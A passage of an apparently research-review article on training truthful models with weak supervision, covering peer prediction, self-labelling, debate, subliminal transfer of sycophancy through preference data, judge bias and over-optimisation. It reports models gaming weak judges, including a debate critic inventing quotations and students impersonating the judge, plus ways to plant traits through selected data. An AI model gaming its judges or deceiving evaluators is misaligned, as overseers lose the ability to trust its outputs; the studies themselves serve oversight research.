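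The results for individual experts are less tidy. The table shows how often an honest copy of Qwen2.5-7B scored higher than a deceptive one.

| Expert | Honest copy scored higher |
|---|---|
| SmolLM-360M | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 67.3% |

Both smaller and larger Qwen models did well, so something other than size must explain why the 3B expert did worse than chance. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several experts on a small set of questions with known answers, which means a developer still needs some clean labels.

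A model told to lie may also behave differently from one that has learned to mislead. The researchers therefore repeated the test with MisleadLM, a model that had become deceptive through ordinary RLHF, and found a similar trend.

Peer prediction is less useful for finding honest mistakes. In another test, the researchers measured how closely each method's scores correlated with the correctness of the answers, using four participants of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. A correlation of 0 means the scores carry no information about correctness. All the correlations are low, partly because answers are marked only as correct or incorrect.

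| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135M | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction did better with the smallest models, but the best result came from asking a 7B model directly. With a 7B expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) provides some early support from other experiments. A 0.6B model examined solutions by GPT-5, some of them deceptive. The deceptive solutions fooled it when it judged them directly, but they scored lower on a measure of how well the solutions predicted one another.

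### Letting the student label its own data

A developer could also do without the weak model and use the student's own consistency. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call their version *internal coherence maximisation*. It searches for a set of labels that a pretrained model finds easy to predict from one another. If the model already has a concept of truth, labels that follow this concept should fit together better than labels that follow no concept at all. The search tries to maximise

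$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples}) - \text{number of contradictions}$$

where $y_i$ is the label for example $x_i$ and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Marking every claim "true" could make the labels very predictable, so the second term penalises contradictions, such as accepting both Canberra and Sydney as the capital. The search has four steps:

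1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model considers most likely, given the labels so far.
3. Resolve any contradictions, changing earlier labels if that raises $U$.
4. Keep the changes if $U$ has risen. Sometimes keep them even if it has fallen, especially early on, so that a poor start doesn't trap the search.

After many repetitions, the researchers fine-tune the model on its own labels. They tested this on TruthfulQA by having Llama 3.1 70B mark each answer option as true or false.

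| Labels used for training | Accuracy on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|
| Correct labels | 92.0% |
| The model's own coherent labels | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o's labels | 81.9% |

The student's own labels were almost as good as the correct ones and much better than those of a capable outside model. With the 8B version of Llama, the student's labels were moderately worse than the correct ones, which makes sense if the method can only bring out what a model has already learned. The test measured whether the model could recognise true answers, not whether it would write them. Surface features may also have helped, since many of TruthfulQA's true answers can be identified by patterns such as frequent negation, which also make labels easy to predict.

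The method can also label preference pairs. A pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet labelled 5,000 of them for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and Wen and colleagues used the labels to train a reward model and then an assistant. This assistant's average score from another reward model matched that of an assistant trained with Anthropic's human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. The evaluation did not score truthfulness separately.

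The search fails when the developer wants labels based on a concept that isn't prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, and the method did no better than chance. A more serious problem for truthfulness is that the labels may follow a different concept that is more prominent than truth.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* tested this with a similar method that uses less compute and several techniques that read a model's internal state. In one test, the prompt said that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, chosen at random. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most of the techniques. When the researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct, almost every technique produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning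 better than their accuracy. Such labels can fit together very well, so a developer can't detect the problem by checking their coherence.

### Debate before a weak judge

In a debate, two stronger models argue for opposite sides to help a weak judge choose an answer. A false claim should be harder to defend when an opponent can expose it. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story and quote from it. The judge couldn't read the story, but a tool marked which quotations were genuine.

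| Help for the judge | Model as judge | People as judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser, arguing for the right answer half the time | 54% | 78% |
| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made the model judge more accurate, but a more persuasive lone adviser made it less accurate. This matters for training because a student that earns rewards from a judge will learn to persuade it.

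However, these judges were missing information that a quotation could supply, whereas a weak model can usually read everything but doesn't understand it well enough. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) included tasks of this kind, including TruthfulQA, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debaters. Judging a debate rather than answering alone made GPT-3.5 slightly more accurate, made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0 and made Gemma 7B less accurate.

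Debate had a clearer advantage when the strong model could choose which answer to defend. If the model chose the wrong answer and nobody opposed it, the judges usually believed it. When an opponent argued against it, the judges caught far more of these errors, but they also rejected more correct answers.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* helps explain the mixed results. Its judges assessed solutions to programming problems and visual puzzles, and a critic could agree or disagree with each solution. The critic raised the judge's F1 score by 7 to 16 points in three pairings of models and made no difference in two. It helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its claims. In one of the pairings that didn't improve, the judge checked the solution in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with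 one. Nearly all the benefit came from the first critique, so a developer who only needs labels may not need a full debate.

Researchers have also used debate to produce training labels. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), two models argued over whether an answer to a science question was correct, and a weak model read their final arguments before labelling the answer for a strong student. Lang, Huang and Li also combined debate with weak supervision in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025).

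In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate with reinforcement learning to train a student model, in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, to solve competition-style maths problems and criticise solutions. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved 66.7% of the problems on its own, judged whether each solution was correct.

| Training | Student's peak accuracy |
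|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on correct answers, and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for longer. When the researchers weakened the judge, letting the student reply to the critic made up for much of the loss. Extra rounds may therefore help more in training than in producing single labels.

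The critic did not become honest. Its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded when the judge rejected them, and late in training it rarely conceded. Before the researchers limited its critiques to 150 words, it won almost every debate by writing at length. Against the weakened judge, it invented quotations. Debate discourages a falsehood only if the judge can tell that someone has exposed it, which is probably harder for disputed facts than for mathematics.

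### When the models share a misconception

The main objection to peer prediction is that agreement among models with the same misconception looks just like agreement on the truth. Suppose three of four participants honestly believe that Sydney is Australia's capital and the fourth knows it is Canberra. As in the earlier example, a source earns 0.88 when the target gives the same answer and −0.22 when it doesn't.

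| Source's answer | Scores against the other three participants | Average |
|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" | 0.88, 0.88, −0.22 | 0.51 |
| "Canberra" | −0.22, −0.22, −0.22 | −0.22 |

The resulting preference pair marks "Sydney" as better, even though all the models answered honestly. The other two methods have a similar weakness. Labels that treat a popular myth as true can still be coherent, and a critic that also treats the myth as true has no basis for objecting to it. The damage depends on how often the models in the pool make the same errors.

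Qiu and colleagues address the worry that their method might only reward answers for resembling those of an honest majority. They repeated their tests with participants from different model families and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants, and small experts kept their advantage. The expert can also learn relationships other than agreement, as in the example of Alice and Bob, where a correct answer helps to predict a mistake.

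This reply is only partly convincing. The deceptive participants had to make up falsehoods and had no particular reason to choose the same ones, whereas models with a shared misconception all give the same false answer. In some tests, the result also depended on how many participants were deceptive. With Mistral-7B as the expert and four participants, honest answers scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. A 360M expert did better, although its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

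The results by subject are another reason for caution. Average peer prediction scores had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy across subjects in mathematics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where popular misconceptions seem most likely to cause trouble. Shared misconceptions may not be the cause, though. The researchers suspect that models' beliefs differ more outside science and mathematics, which would also weaken the method.

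The best evidence against the objection comes from internal coherence maximisation. TruthfulQA consists largely of questions that invite popular misconceptions, yet Llama 3.1 70B reached 90.9% on it without outside labels. A large model can apparently distinguish what people often say from what is true, at least for myths that someone has corrected in writing. The result is less reassuring about errors nobody has noticed yet, because the model has read no corrections of them. A direct test of peer prediction would use questions on which most participants honestly believe the same falsehood and one knows better. It would count how often the expert's scores favour the participant that is right.

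## Which traits of the models that write the data pass to the student?

A student can pick up traits of the models that wrote its training data, even traits that no single answer displays. The clearest evidence comes from Olmo 3, the family of open models trained with delta learning. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that preference training made the 7B model far more likely to give up a correct answer when a user objected, even though the training data contained no examples of a model doing so.

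### How the student learned to give in

In each short test conversation, the model answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, and the user then objects, for example by saying "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The researchers used 11 objections and 1,000 questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first. The sycophantic agreement rate is the share of conversations in which the model switches from the right answer to a wrong one.

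Olmo-3-7B's rate was 12% after SFT, 32% after DPO and 33% after the final stage of reinforcement learning, so nearly all of the increase came from preference training. About half of the preference data consisted of answers by Qwen3-32B paired with worse answers by Qwen3-0.6B. In most of the remaining pairs, GPT-4.1 had judged answers from a pool of 23 models. To separate the two sources, the researchers trained new students from the SFT model:

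- Only the pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged: 21%.
- Only the Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B pairs: 35% in the main text and 38% in the detailed results.
- The same Qwen pairs with the labels reversed: 0.6%.

The student's sycophancy came from the stronger author, Qwen3-32B, which gave in to 13.6% of the objections. The weaker author, Qwen3-0.6B, gave in to only 0.6%, and this contrast made the stronger model's habit stand out. Qwen3-32B was not especially sycophantic, since five of the other eight models that the researchers used as authors gave in more often, but the student gave in more than twice as often as Qwen3-32B did. Training also exaggerated a trait in the experiment on bold headings, where pairs that favoured three headings over two produced a student that wrote 81.

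When the objection named a particular wrong option, as in "No, the answer is B", the 0.6B model gave in 59% of the time, compared with 54% for the 32B model. It may repeat its answer unless the user offers another one to copy, so we shouldn't conclude that it is more honest.

### Why the ratio between the authors matters

DPO's reward depends on the change in an answer's log-probability. If one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is the logarithm of how much more likely the first model is to write a given answer. Blank and colleagues therefore predicted that the student's sycophancy would depend on

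$$\ln\frac{s_C}{s_R}$$

where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the sycophantic agreement rates of the chosen and rejected authors. For the Qwen pair in Olmo 3, the ratio is about 22.5 and its logarithm is 3.1. The formula implies that a low rate in the chosen author is no protection. An author that gives in 2% of the time, paired with one that gives in 0.1% of the time, has almost as high a ratio.

The researchers tested this by training 15 students on the same prompts with different pairs of models writing the data, always from one model family. The log-ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates ($R^2 = 0.76$). The table shows six of the pairs. Before training, the student's rate was 12.5%.

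| Chosen author over rejected author | Chosen author's rate | Rejected author's rate | Log-ratio | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 13.6% | 0.6% | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Llama 8B over Llama 1B | 44.9% | 24.2% | 0.6 | 22.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B over OLMo-2-32B | 46.4% | 27.1% | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B over OLMo-2-7B | 27.1% | 46.4% | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-14B over Qwen3-4B | 5.3% | 6.7% | −0.2 | 24.5% |
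| Qwen3-0.6B over Qwen3-32B | 0.6% | 13.6% | −3.1 | 0.6% |

Larger models usually gave in more often, so the correlation could reflect ability instead of sycophancy. The two OLMo-2 rows help separate these explanations because the smaller model in that family is more sycophantic. The student's rate rose when the smaller model wrote the chosen answers and stayed about the same when the larger one did, as the formula predicts. The Qwen3-14B over Qwen3-4B row fits much less well, because the student's rate doubled even though the 14B model gave in slightly less often than the 4B model. The ratio is therefore a useful warning sign, but some other difference between larger and smaller models probably contributes too.

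Reversing the labels almost eliminated sycophantic agreement, but it also lowered the student's accuracy on MMLU from 56.3% to 39.3%, so it is not a practical remedy.

### Why filtering the data did not help

Nobody could have found the problem by reading the pairs. Only 4% of the data was multi-turn conversations. Users corrected a factual point in only 11 of about 260,000 pairs, and in those the chosen answer was better than the rejected one but no more submissive.

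The student could still have learned a general preference for agreeing with users. To check, the researchers had a language model, Sonnet 5, rate how strongly every answer endorsed the user's view. The chosen answers showed agreement 5.9% of the time and the rejected ones 6.4%. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, it was the chosen answer only 10.6% of the time. Taken individually, these pairs favor correcting users, yet the student trained on them became more willing to abandon the truth.

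Blank and colleagues also tried to find and remove the examples responsible, by comparing each pair's effect on the model's internal state with the change that DPO had caused. In earlier work, removing the top 30,000 examples found this way had reduced a different fault by 63%. Here, removing as many as 60,000 did not reduce sycophantic agreement. The reason seems to be that each pair contributes a little and no small group is responsible. When the student was trained on random subsets of the Qwen pairs, its rate of sycophantic agreement was 14% with 10,000 pairs, 27% with 50,000 and 33% with 100,000.

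The training method and the models that wrote the answers mattered more than filtering. SFT on the chosen answers raised the rate to 21%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's, because SFT does not push the student away from the model that wrote the rejected answers. Six other methods that learn from both good and bad answers raised it at least as much as DPO.

Using answers from many models also seems to help, since no single model's habits then separate the chosen answers from the rejected ones. Training on the official Tülu 3 preference data, which draws on many models, lowered Tülu-3-8B's rate of sycophantic agreement from 11% to 7%. When the researchers kept the prompts but replaced the answers with pairs from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the rate rose to 27%.

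These results come from one kind of test on students with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they depend on how the user objects. When the user named a wrong option, the Olmo student already gave in 97.5% of the time after SFT, so its rate could hardly rise. The Tülu student started at 71% on these objections, and training on the Qwen pairs lowered its rate to 60%. That also fits the ratio, because the two Qwen authors hardly differ on these objections.

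Even so, the finding qualifies the gains in truthfulness from delta learning in earlier experiments. In TruthfulQA and PopQA, the student answers each question only once, so it could improve on both while becoming less likely to stand by its answers.

### How unrelated data can carry a trait

The ratio explains what the student would learn from conversations in which users object, but the pairs contain none. Something must therefore connect the ordinary answers in the pairs with behaviour that those answers never show. Research on *subliminal learning* may explain this connection.

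Cloud and colleagues first described the effect in 2025. They instructed a model to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and filtered out any reference to the animal. After training on those numbers, a second copy of the model named the owl as its favourite animal much more often. Traits largely failed to transfer between models with different starting weights. According to their theory, two copies of a model respond to a change in similar ways, so training one to imitate the other's outputs on any subject moves it in a similar direction.

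*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes that direction more precisely. A steering vector is a fixed change to a model's internal state that shifts its behaviour. The researchers calculated one by averaging the difference that an instruction such as "You love cats" made to the teacher's internal state. Removing this vector while the teacher wrote its numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. Training changed the student's internal state in a similar way, and undoing that change removed more than half of the new preference.

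This also explains why only some traits pass. For four animals, adding the vector to the model did not change its stated preference, and students trained on the corresponding numbers did not acquire those preferences. Different models represent the same idea with different vectors, which would weaken transfer between them.

However, weak transfer is still some transfer. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) repeated the number experiment with many combinations of small models. It compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how often a student's preference for the animal exceeded that of every control, and the typical gain in those cases.

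| Relation between teacher and student | Student exceeded every control | Median gain in those cases |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

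All of these shares are above chance, so the effect doesn't require shared weights or a shared architecture. But it is many times smaller between different models.

In a second experiment, the student learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible next word. A preference for bears passed from a model with 160 million parameters to every larger model tested in its family, up to 2.8 billion parameters. The small model acquired little from any of the larger ones. Weak supervision also has a smaller model teach a larger one, but preference pairs do not contain the teacher's probabilities. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from a similar training signal, almost nothing passed from the 160-million-parameter model to one with 410 million.

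Tang and colleagues also dispute one part of the steering-vector explanation. They obtained transfer with plain gradient descent after raising the learning rate, whereas Blank, Bhatia and colleagues had concluded that transfer requires an optimiser that scales its steps separately for each parameter.

### Small tilts that add up

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, give an account that applies directly to preference pairs. They start from the observation that a language model's log-probabilities have a simple approximate structure:

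$$\log \Pr(y \mid x, s) \approx \langle \psi(x,y),\, \phi(s) \rangle$$

Here $s$ is an instruction that sets the model's general behaviour, such as "You really love owls", and $\phi(s)$ is a vector that represents it. The vector $\psi(x,y)$ represents a prompt and an answer. The product on the right is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. Almost every answer therefore has some slight connection with almost every instruction, even if they are unrelated in meaning.

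For a preference pair, the strength of the connection is the amount by which the instruction increases the model's preference for the chosen answer:

$$w = \big[\log \Pr(y_w \mid x,s) - \log \Pr(y_l \mid x,s)\big] - \big[\log \Pr(y_w \mid x) - \log \Pr(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Suppose $w$ is 0.01 in size for each of 25,000 pairs. If its sign is random, the values mostly cancel and their sum is typically about 1.6 in size. But 25,000 pairs with a positive sign add up to 250. *Logit-linear selection* finds such pairs by scoring every pair in an existing dataset, then trains the student on the highest-scoring ones. Aden-Ali and colleagues used it to make students answer in Spanish after training on pairs that contained no Spanish, and the effects carried over to students from other model families. Syla and Li's (2026) lecture notes on the work explain this transfer by assuming that different models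 represent prompts and answers in roughly the same way.

The same reasoning may explain what happened to Olmo 3. In about half of its preference data, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one. Most of those pairs would tilt slightly towards the larger model's habits even without selection. One further result fits this explanation. When Blank, Ying and colleagues applied logit-linear selection to the Qwen pairs, students trained on the 25,000 pairs that scored highest for yielding to pressure were less than 3 points more sycophantic than students trained on random pairs. With Olmo 3's own training settings, the two groups did not differ. On an older and more varied dataset, selection did make the student more sycophantic.

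A weak model can also pass on a trait by choosing pairs that others have written. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, instructed a 1B model to be extremely sycophantic and used it to select 25,000 of 740,000 ordinary preference pairs. They trained five students on the selection, four of them unrelated to the 1B model and some seven or eight times its size. All five became more likely to change their answers to factual questions to suit a belief the user had expressed. Students trained on randomly selected pairs did not change as much.

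Labels alone can pass a trait to the student when the labeller and the student are copies of one model. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had an unbiased student write five number sequences for each prompt. A copy instructed to love cats acted as the labeller. The chosen answer was the sequence whose likelihood this instruction increased most, and the rejected answer was the one it favoured least. After DPO, the student's preference for cats was 5.5 points higher than a control student's, and with reversed labels it was 7.9 points lower. The effect was weaker for pandas, and the experiment did not include a labeller of a different size.

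### From favourite animals to truthfulness

The animal experiments are only a rough guide, because a love of owls is a different kind of trait from a habit of making false statements. The traits that seem to pass most easily are general dispositions that a short instruction can describe and that the student could already adopt. Yielding to users is one example, and sounding certain or guessing instead of admitting ignorance might be others.

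A particular false belief, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, is less likely to pass to the student. Syla and Li suggest that these experiments amplify tendencies a model already has rather than add new information. The Olmo results are consistent with that, because DPO more than doubled the rate of sycophantic agreement while accuracy on MMLU, a test of knowledge, rose slightly, from 56.3% to 57.5%. A direct test would give the model that writes the chosen responses a specific misconception, remove every pair on that subject, and check whether the student still learns it. None of the experiments described here did this.

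A student may also pick up a different trait from the one its teacher, the model that writes the data, has. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured how training on one preference changed 29 related ones. For example, a teacher that loved emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. In 75% of the 900 comparisons, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. All the teachers and students were copies of the same model, but the result suggests that testing a student only for its teacher's known faults could miss related ones.

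Names for traits can also be misleading. Blank, Ying and colleagues found that telling the Olmo SFT model it was "extremely sycophantic" hardly increased how often it changed its answers, but telling it that it yielded to social pressure raised the rate from 23% to 39%. A dataset that passes one form of sycophancy to the student may therefore leave another unchanged.

Because the signal is spread over the whole dataset, a useful check has to examine all of it at once. Hu and colleagues search for the instruction that would best explain all the labels. For the pairs selected for sycophancy, one search returned an instruction to "do exactly as you're told" and ignore any doubts. Other searches on the same data returned only a request for a friendly, playful tone, so a harmless result doesn't prove that the data is safe.

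### Length and style

Students also inherit visible habits, which are easier to detect but can still distort measurements of truthfulness. In the Olmo experiments, the researchers limited each answer to an MMLU question to 16 tokens and marked it wrong if it did not name an option. Before preference training, 1.9% of the student's answers failed this way. When Qwen3-0.6B wrote the chosen answers, the share rose to 11%, 21% or 43%, depending on which larger model wrote the rejected ones. Blank, Ying and colleagues attribute most of these failures to a wordy style that the students learned from the small model.

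In the worst case, measured accuracy fell from 56.3% to 27.9%. Among the answers that named an option, it fell only from about 57% to 49%. The student had become somewhat less accurate, but most of the measured loss came from its style, which led it to give answers that named no option. Inherited style could also raise a wordy student's score if the judge prefers long answers.

A student's style can show which model taught it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the same student on answers by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. A small classifier correctly identified which of the three copies had written an answer 82% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

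### Judges that favour their own students

Li and colleagues also showed that this inheritance can bias evaluation. They compared the trained students in pairs, with their teachers as judges. The *preference leakage score* measures how much better a student does when its own teacher judges. Suppose a student wins 60% of comparisons when its teacher judges and 40% when the other student's teacher does. Its average is 50%, and 60% is a fifth higher than that, so its leakage is 20%. The score is the average of the two students' leakage.

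| Relation between the model that wrote the data and the judge | Average leakage |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The judge's own student wrote the data | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

These figures come from Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini. The score was close to zero when the two teachers were GPT-4o and Llama, so the effect was not universal.

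The judges could not reliably recognise their students, so they were not favouring them deliberately. They seem to have responded to familiar style. In a repeat of the experiment with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove stylistic habits while keeping their content reduced leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and higher on open-ended tasks such as writing. Checks of individual facts may therefore suffer less from this bias than overall ratings of an essay or a biography.

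Preference training with DPO produced much less leakage than SFT (5.2% compared with 23.6%), but the teacher's role differed as well as the training method. The teacher wrote the answers for SFT and only judged existing answers for DPO. The lower figure may therefore mean that a model passes on less of its style when it labels answers than when it writes them.

A developer can avoid much of the problem by evaluating the student with a judge from an unrelated family. Li and colleagues also tested corrections for when that is not possible. The best one estimated the judge's bias from a separate set of examples and adjusted its scores, which reduced a measure of biased errors from 17.8 to 7.3.

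### Errors that models share

A change of judge helps less if the new judge makes the same mistakes as the student, which can happen even when the two come from different families. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measure how similar two models' errors are. Their measure extends an older one:

$$k = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

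In the older version, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two models with 90% accuracy and independent errors would agree on 82% of questions, because both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they agree on 91%, $k$ is 0.5. The new version also accounts for the models' confidence, and it counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. This matters for preference data, where the danger is that the author and the student give the same wrong answer.

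Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 other models' answers to difficult questions without access to the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, since more accurate models also tend to resemble good judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, to be correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. If Qwen2.5-72B labelled preference pairs from these two models, it could favour the less truthful one.

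Shared errors also limit what a student can learn. In weak-to-strong experiments with 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets, students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their weak supervisors. A supervisor can correct some of the student's mistakes if its own are different, but it will confirm any they share.

Goel and colleagues found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. This favours using a weak model to write the data, because a small model's mistakes may be less like the student's than another leading model's would be. It is also a reason to choose a weak model from a different family than the student, and doing so would reduce most forms of hidden transfer too. However, the Olmo student acquired sycophantic agreement from two Qwen models, even though they belong to a different family.

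## What happens when a strong model is optimised against a weaker judge?

A student can copy faults from the models behind its training data, and training can also make those faults worse. If a judge overrates some kind of false answer, rewarding the student for high scores from that judge makes such answers more common, even if the student rarely wrote them before. The judge's score then keeps rising after true quality has levelled off or begun to fall, which is called over-optimisation.

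Choosing the judge's favourite from several answers has the same effect without any training. Suppose a student answers questions about capital cities in three ways:

- 60% of its answers are correct, and the judge scores them 7.
- 35% are careless errors, which score 4.
- 5% are convincing errors, such as a detailed account of how Sydney became the capital, which score 9.

| Answers to choose from | Judge's average score for its favourite | Favourites that are correct |
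|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.05 | 60% |
| 2 | 6.83 | 78% |
| 10 | 7.80 | 60% |
| 100 | 8.99 | 0.6% |

The judge helps when it chooses between two answers, because it mostly has to reject careless errors. A set of 100 answers almost always contains a convincing error, and the judge picks it. The judge is equally flawed in every row, so only the number of answers searched explains the collapse.

A more capable student could make this worse by writing errors that are more convincing, but it also makes fewer errors. If convincing errors made up 1% of the answers instead of 5%, the judge's favourite from a set of 100 would still be correct about 37% of the time.

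### The first measurements

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation using a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. They trained judges of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on comparisons labelled by this gold model. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter student against each judge, either by selection, as in the example, or by reinforcement learning.

They tracked how far the student had moved from its starting point with the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Its square root, $d$, is 0.44 for the best of 2 answers and 1.90 for the best of 100. Gold reward followed two simple curves:

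$$R_{\text{selection}} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Here $a$ sets the initial gain and $b$ sets how quickly the judge's errors reduce that gain. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.25, the selection curve peaks at $d = 2$, equivalent to choosing the best of about 147 answers, and returns to zero at $d = 4$.

Larger judges had a smaller $b$, so the student could gain more before its gold reward fell. Training the judge on more data also helped, but judges of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

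The student's size had little effect on how much it over-optimised against the judge. With a 12-million-parameter judge, a 6B student started with a higher gold reward than a 1.2B student and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance. The gap between the judge's score and the gold score was also nearly the same. The researchers tested only two student sizes, and they warn that more capable models might actively manipulate a judge, which theirs could not do.

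*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* repeated the experiment with newer models, using judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and a 4B student. The highest gold reward the student could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the judge. By that rule, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the highest reachable reward by only about 40%. The paper therefore recommends letting the student's permitted drift, measured by KL divergence, grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

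### When the judge approves more and the answers are no better

Those curves track gold reward, so they don't show whether answers became false. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested this on maths problems. Qwen3-4B answered them, judged its own answers and was trained with DPO to prefer the ones it had accepted. The share of test answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When the training pairs were based on correctness instead, the judge's acceptance rate hardly changed and accuracy rose by about 3 points.

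The judge in this experiment was as strong as the student, but a stronger judge didn't solve the problem. Qwen3-14B, which wasn't used in training, accepted 57% of the student's wrong answers before training and 77% afterwards, so the student had learned to make errors that judges in general accept.

The damage depends on how often the student is wrong. If $A$ is its accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $m$ the share of right answers that it rejects, the judge overstates accuracy by

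$$(1-A)\,f - A\,m$$

which can't exceed $1-A$. The student's accuracy was so low because it had to answer without reasoning first, which left the judge room to overstate it by 80 points. When a student could reason, its accuracy was 84% and the overstatement after training was 9 points. On TruthfulQA, where 89% of the student's answers were truthful before training, Zhou found no inflation at all. That is reassuring about familiar myths, but a strong student will still make many errors on questions at the limit of its ability, which a weaker judge is least able to check.

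*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested 12 pairings of students and judges on similar maths problems. Wang trained the students with reinforcement learning, using the judges' live scores as the reward. The table shows results before training and after 150 steps.

| Judge | Student | Answers the judge accepts | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
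| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| None (correctness as the reward) | Qwen2.5 1.5B | – | 61% → 65% |

Even a judge almost five times the student's size came to accept more of the student's answers, although the student did not become measurably more accurate. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start accepted fewer additional wrong answers. Wang found no clear evidence that the gap in ability between judge and student had a separate effect. However, 12 pairings are too few to settle this, and the only judge smaller than its student solved about as many problems as the student did.

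In the debate experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the judge was clearly weaker than the trained student. Without a critic, the student improved at first, then became less accurate while its reward kept rising. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained text that impersonated the judge or another participant. The judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Weakening the judge further made this happen sooner. Training against a weak judge can therefore help at first, but a developer without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop.

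### People as the weaker judge

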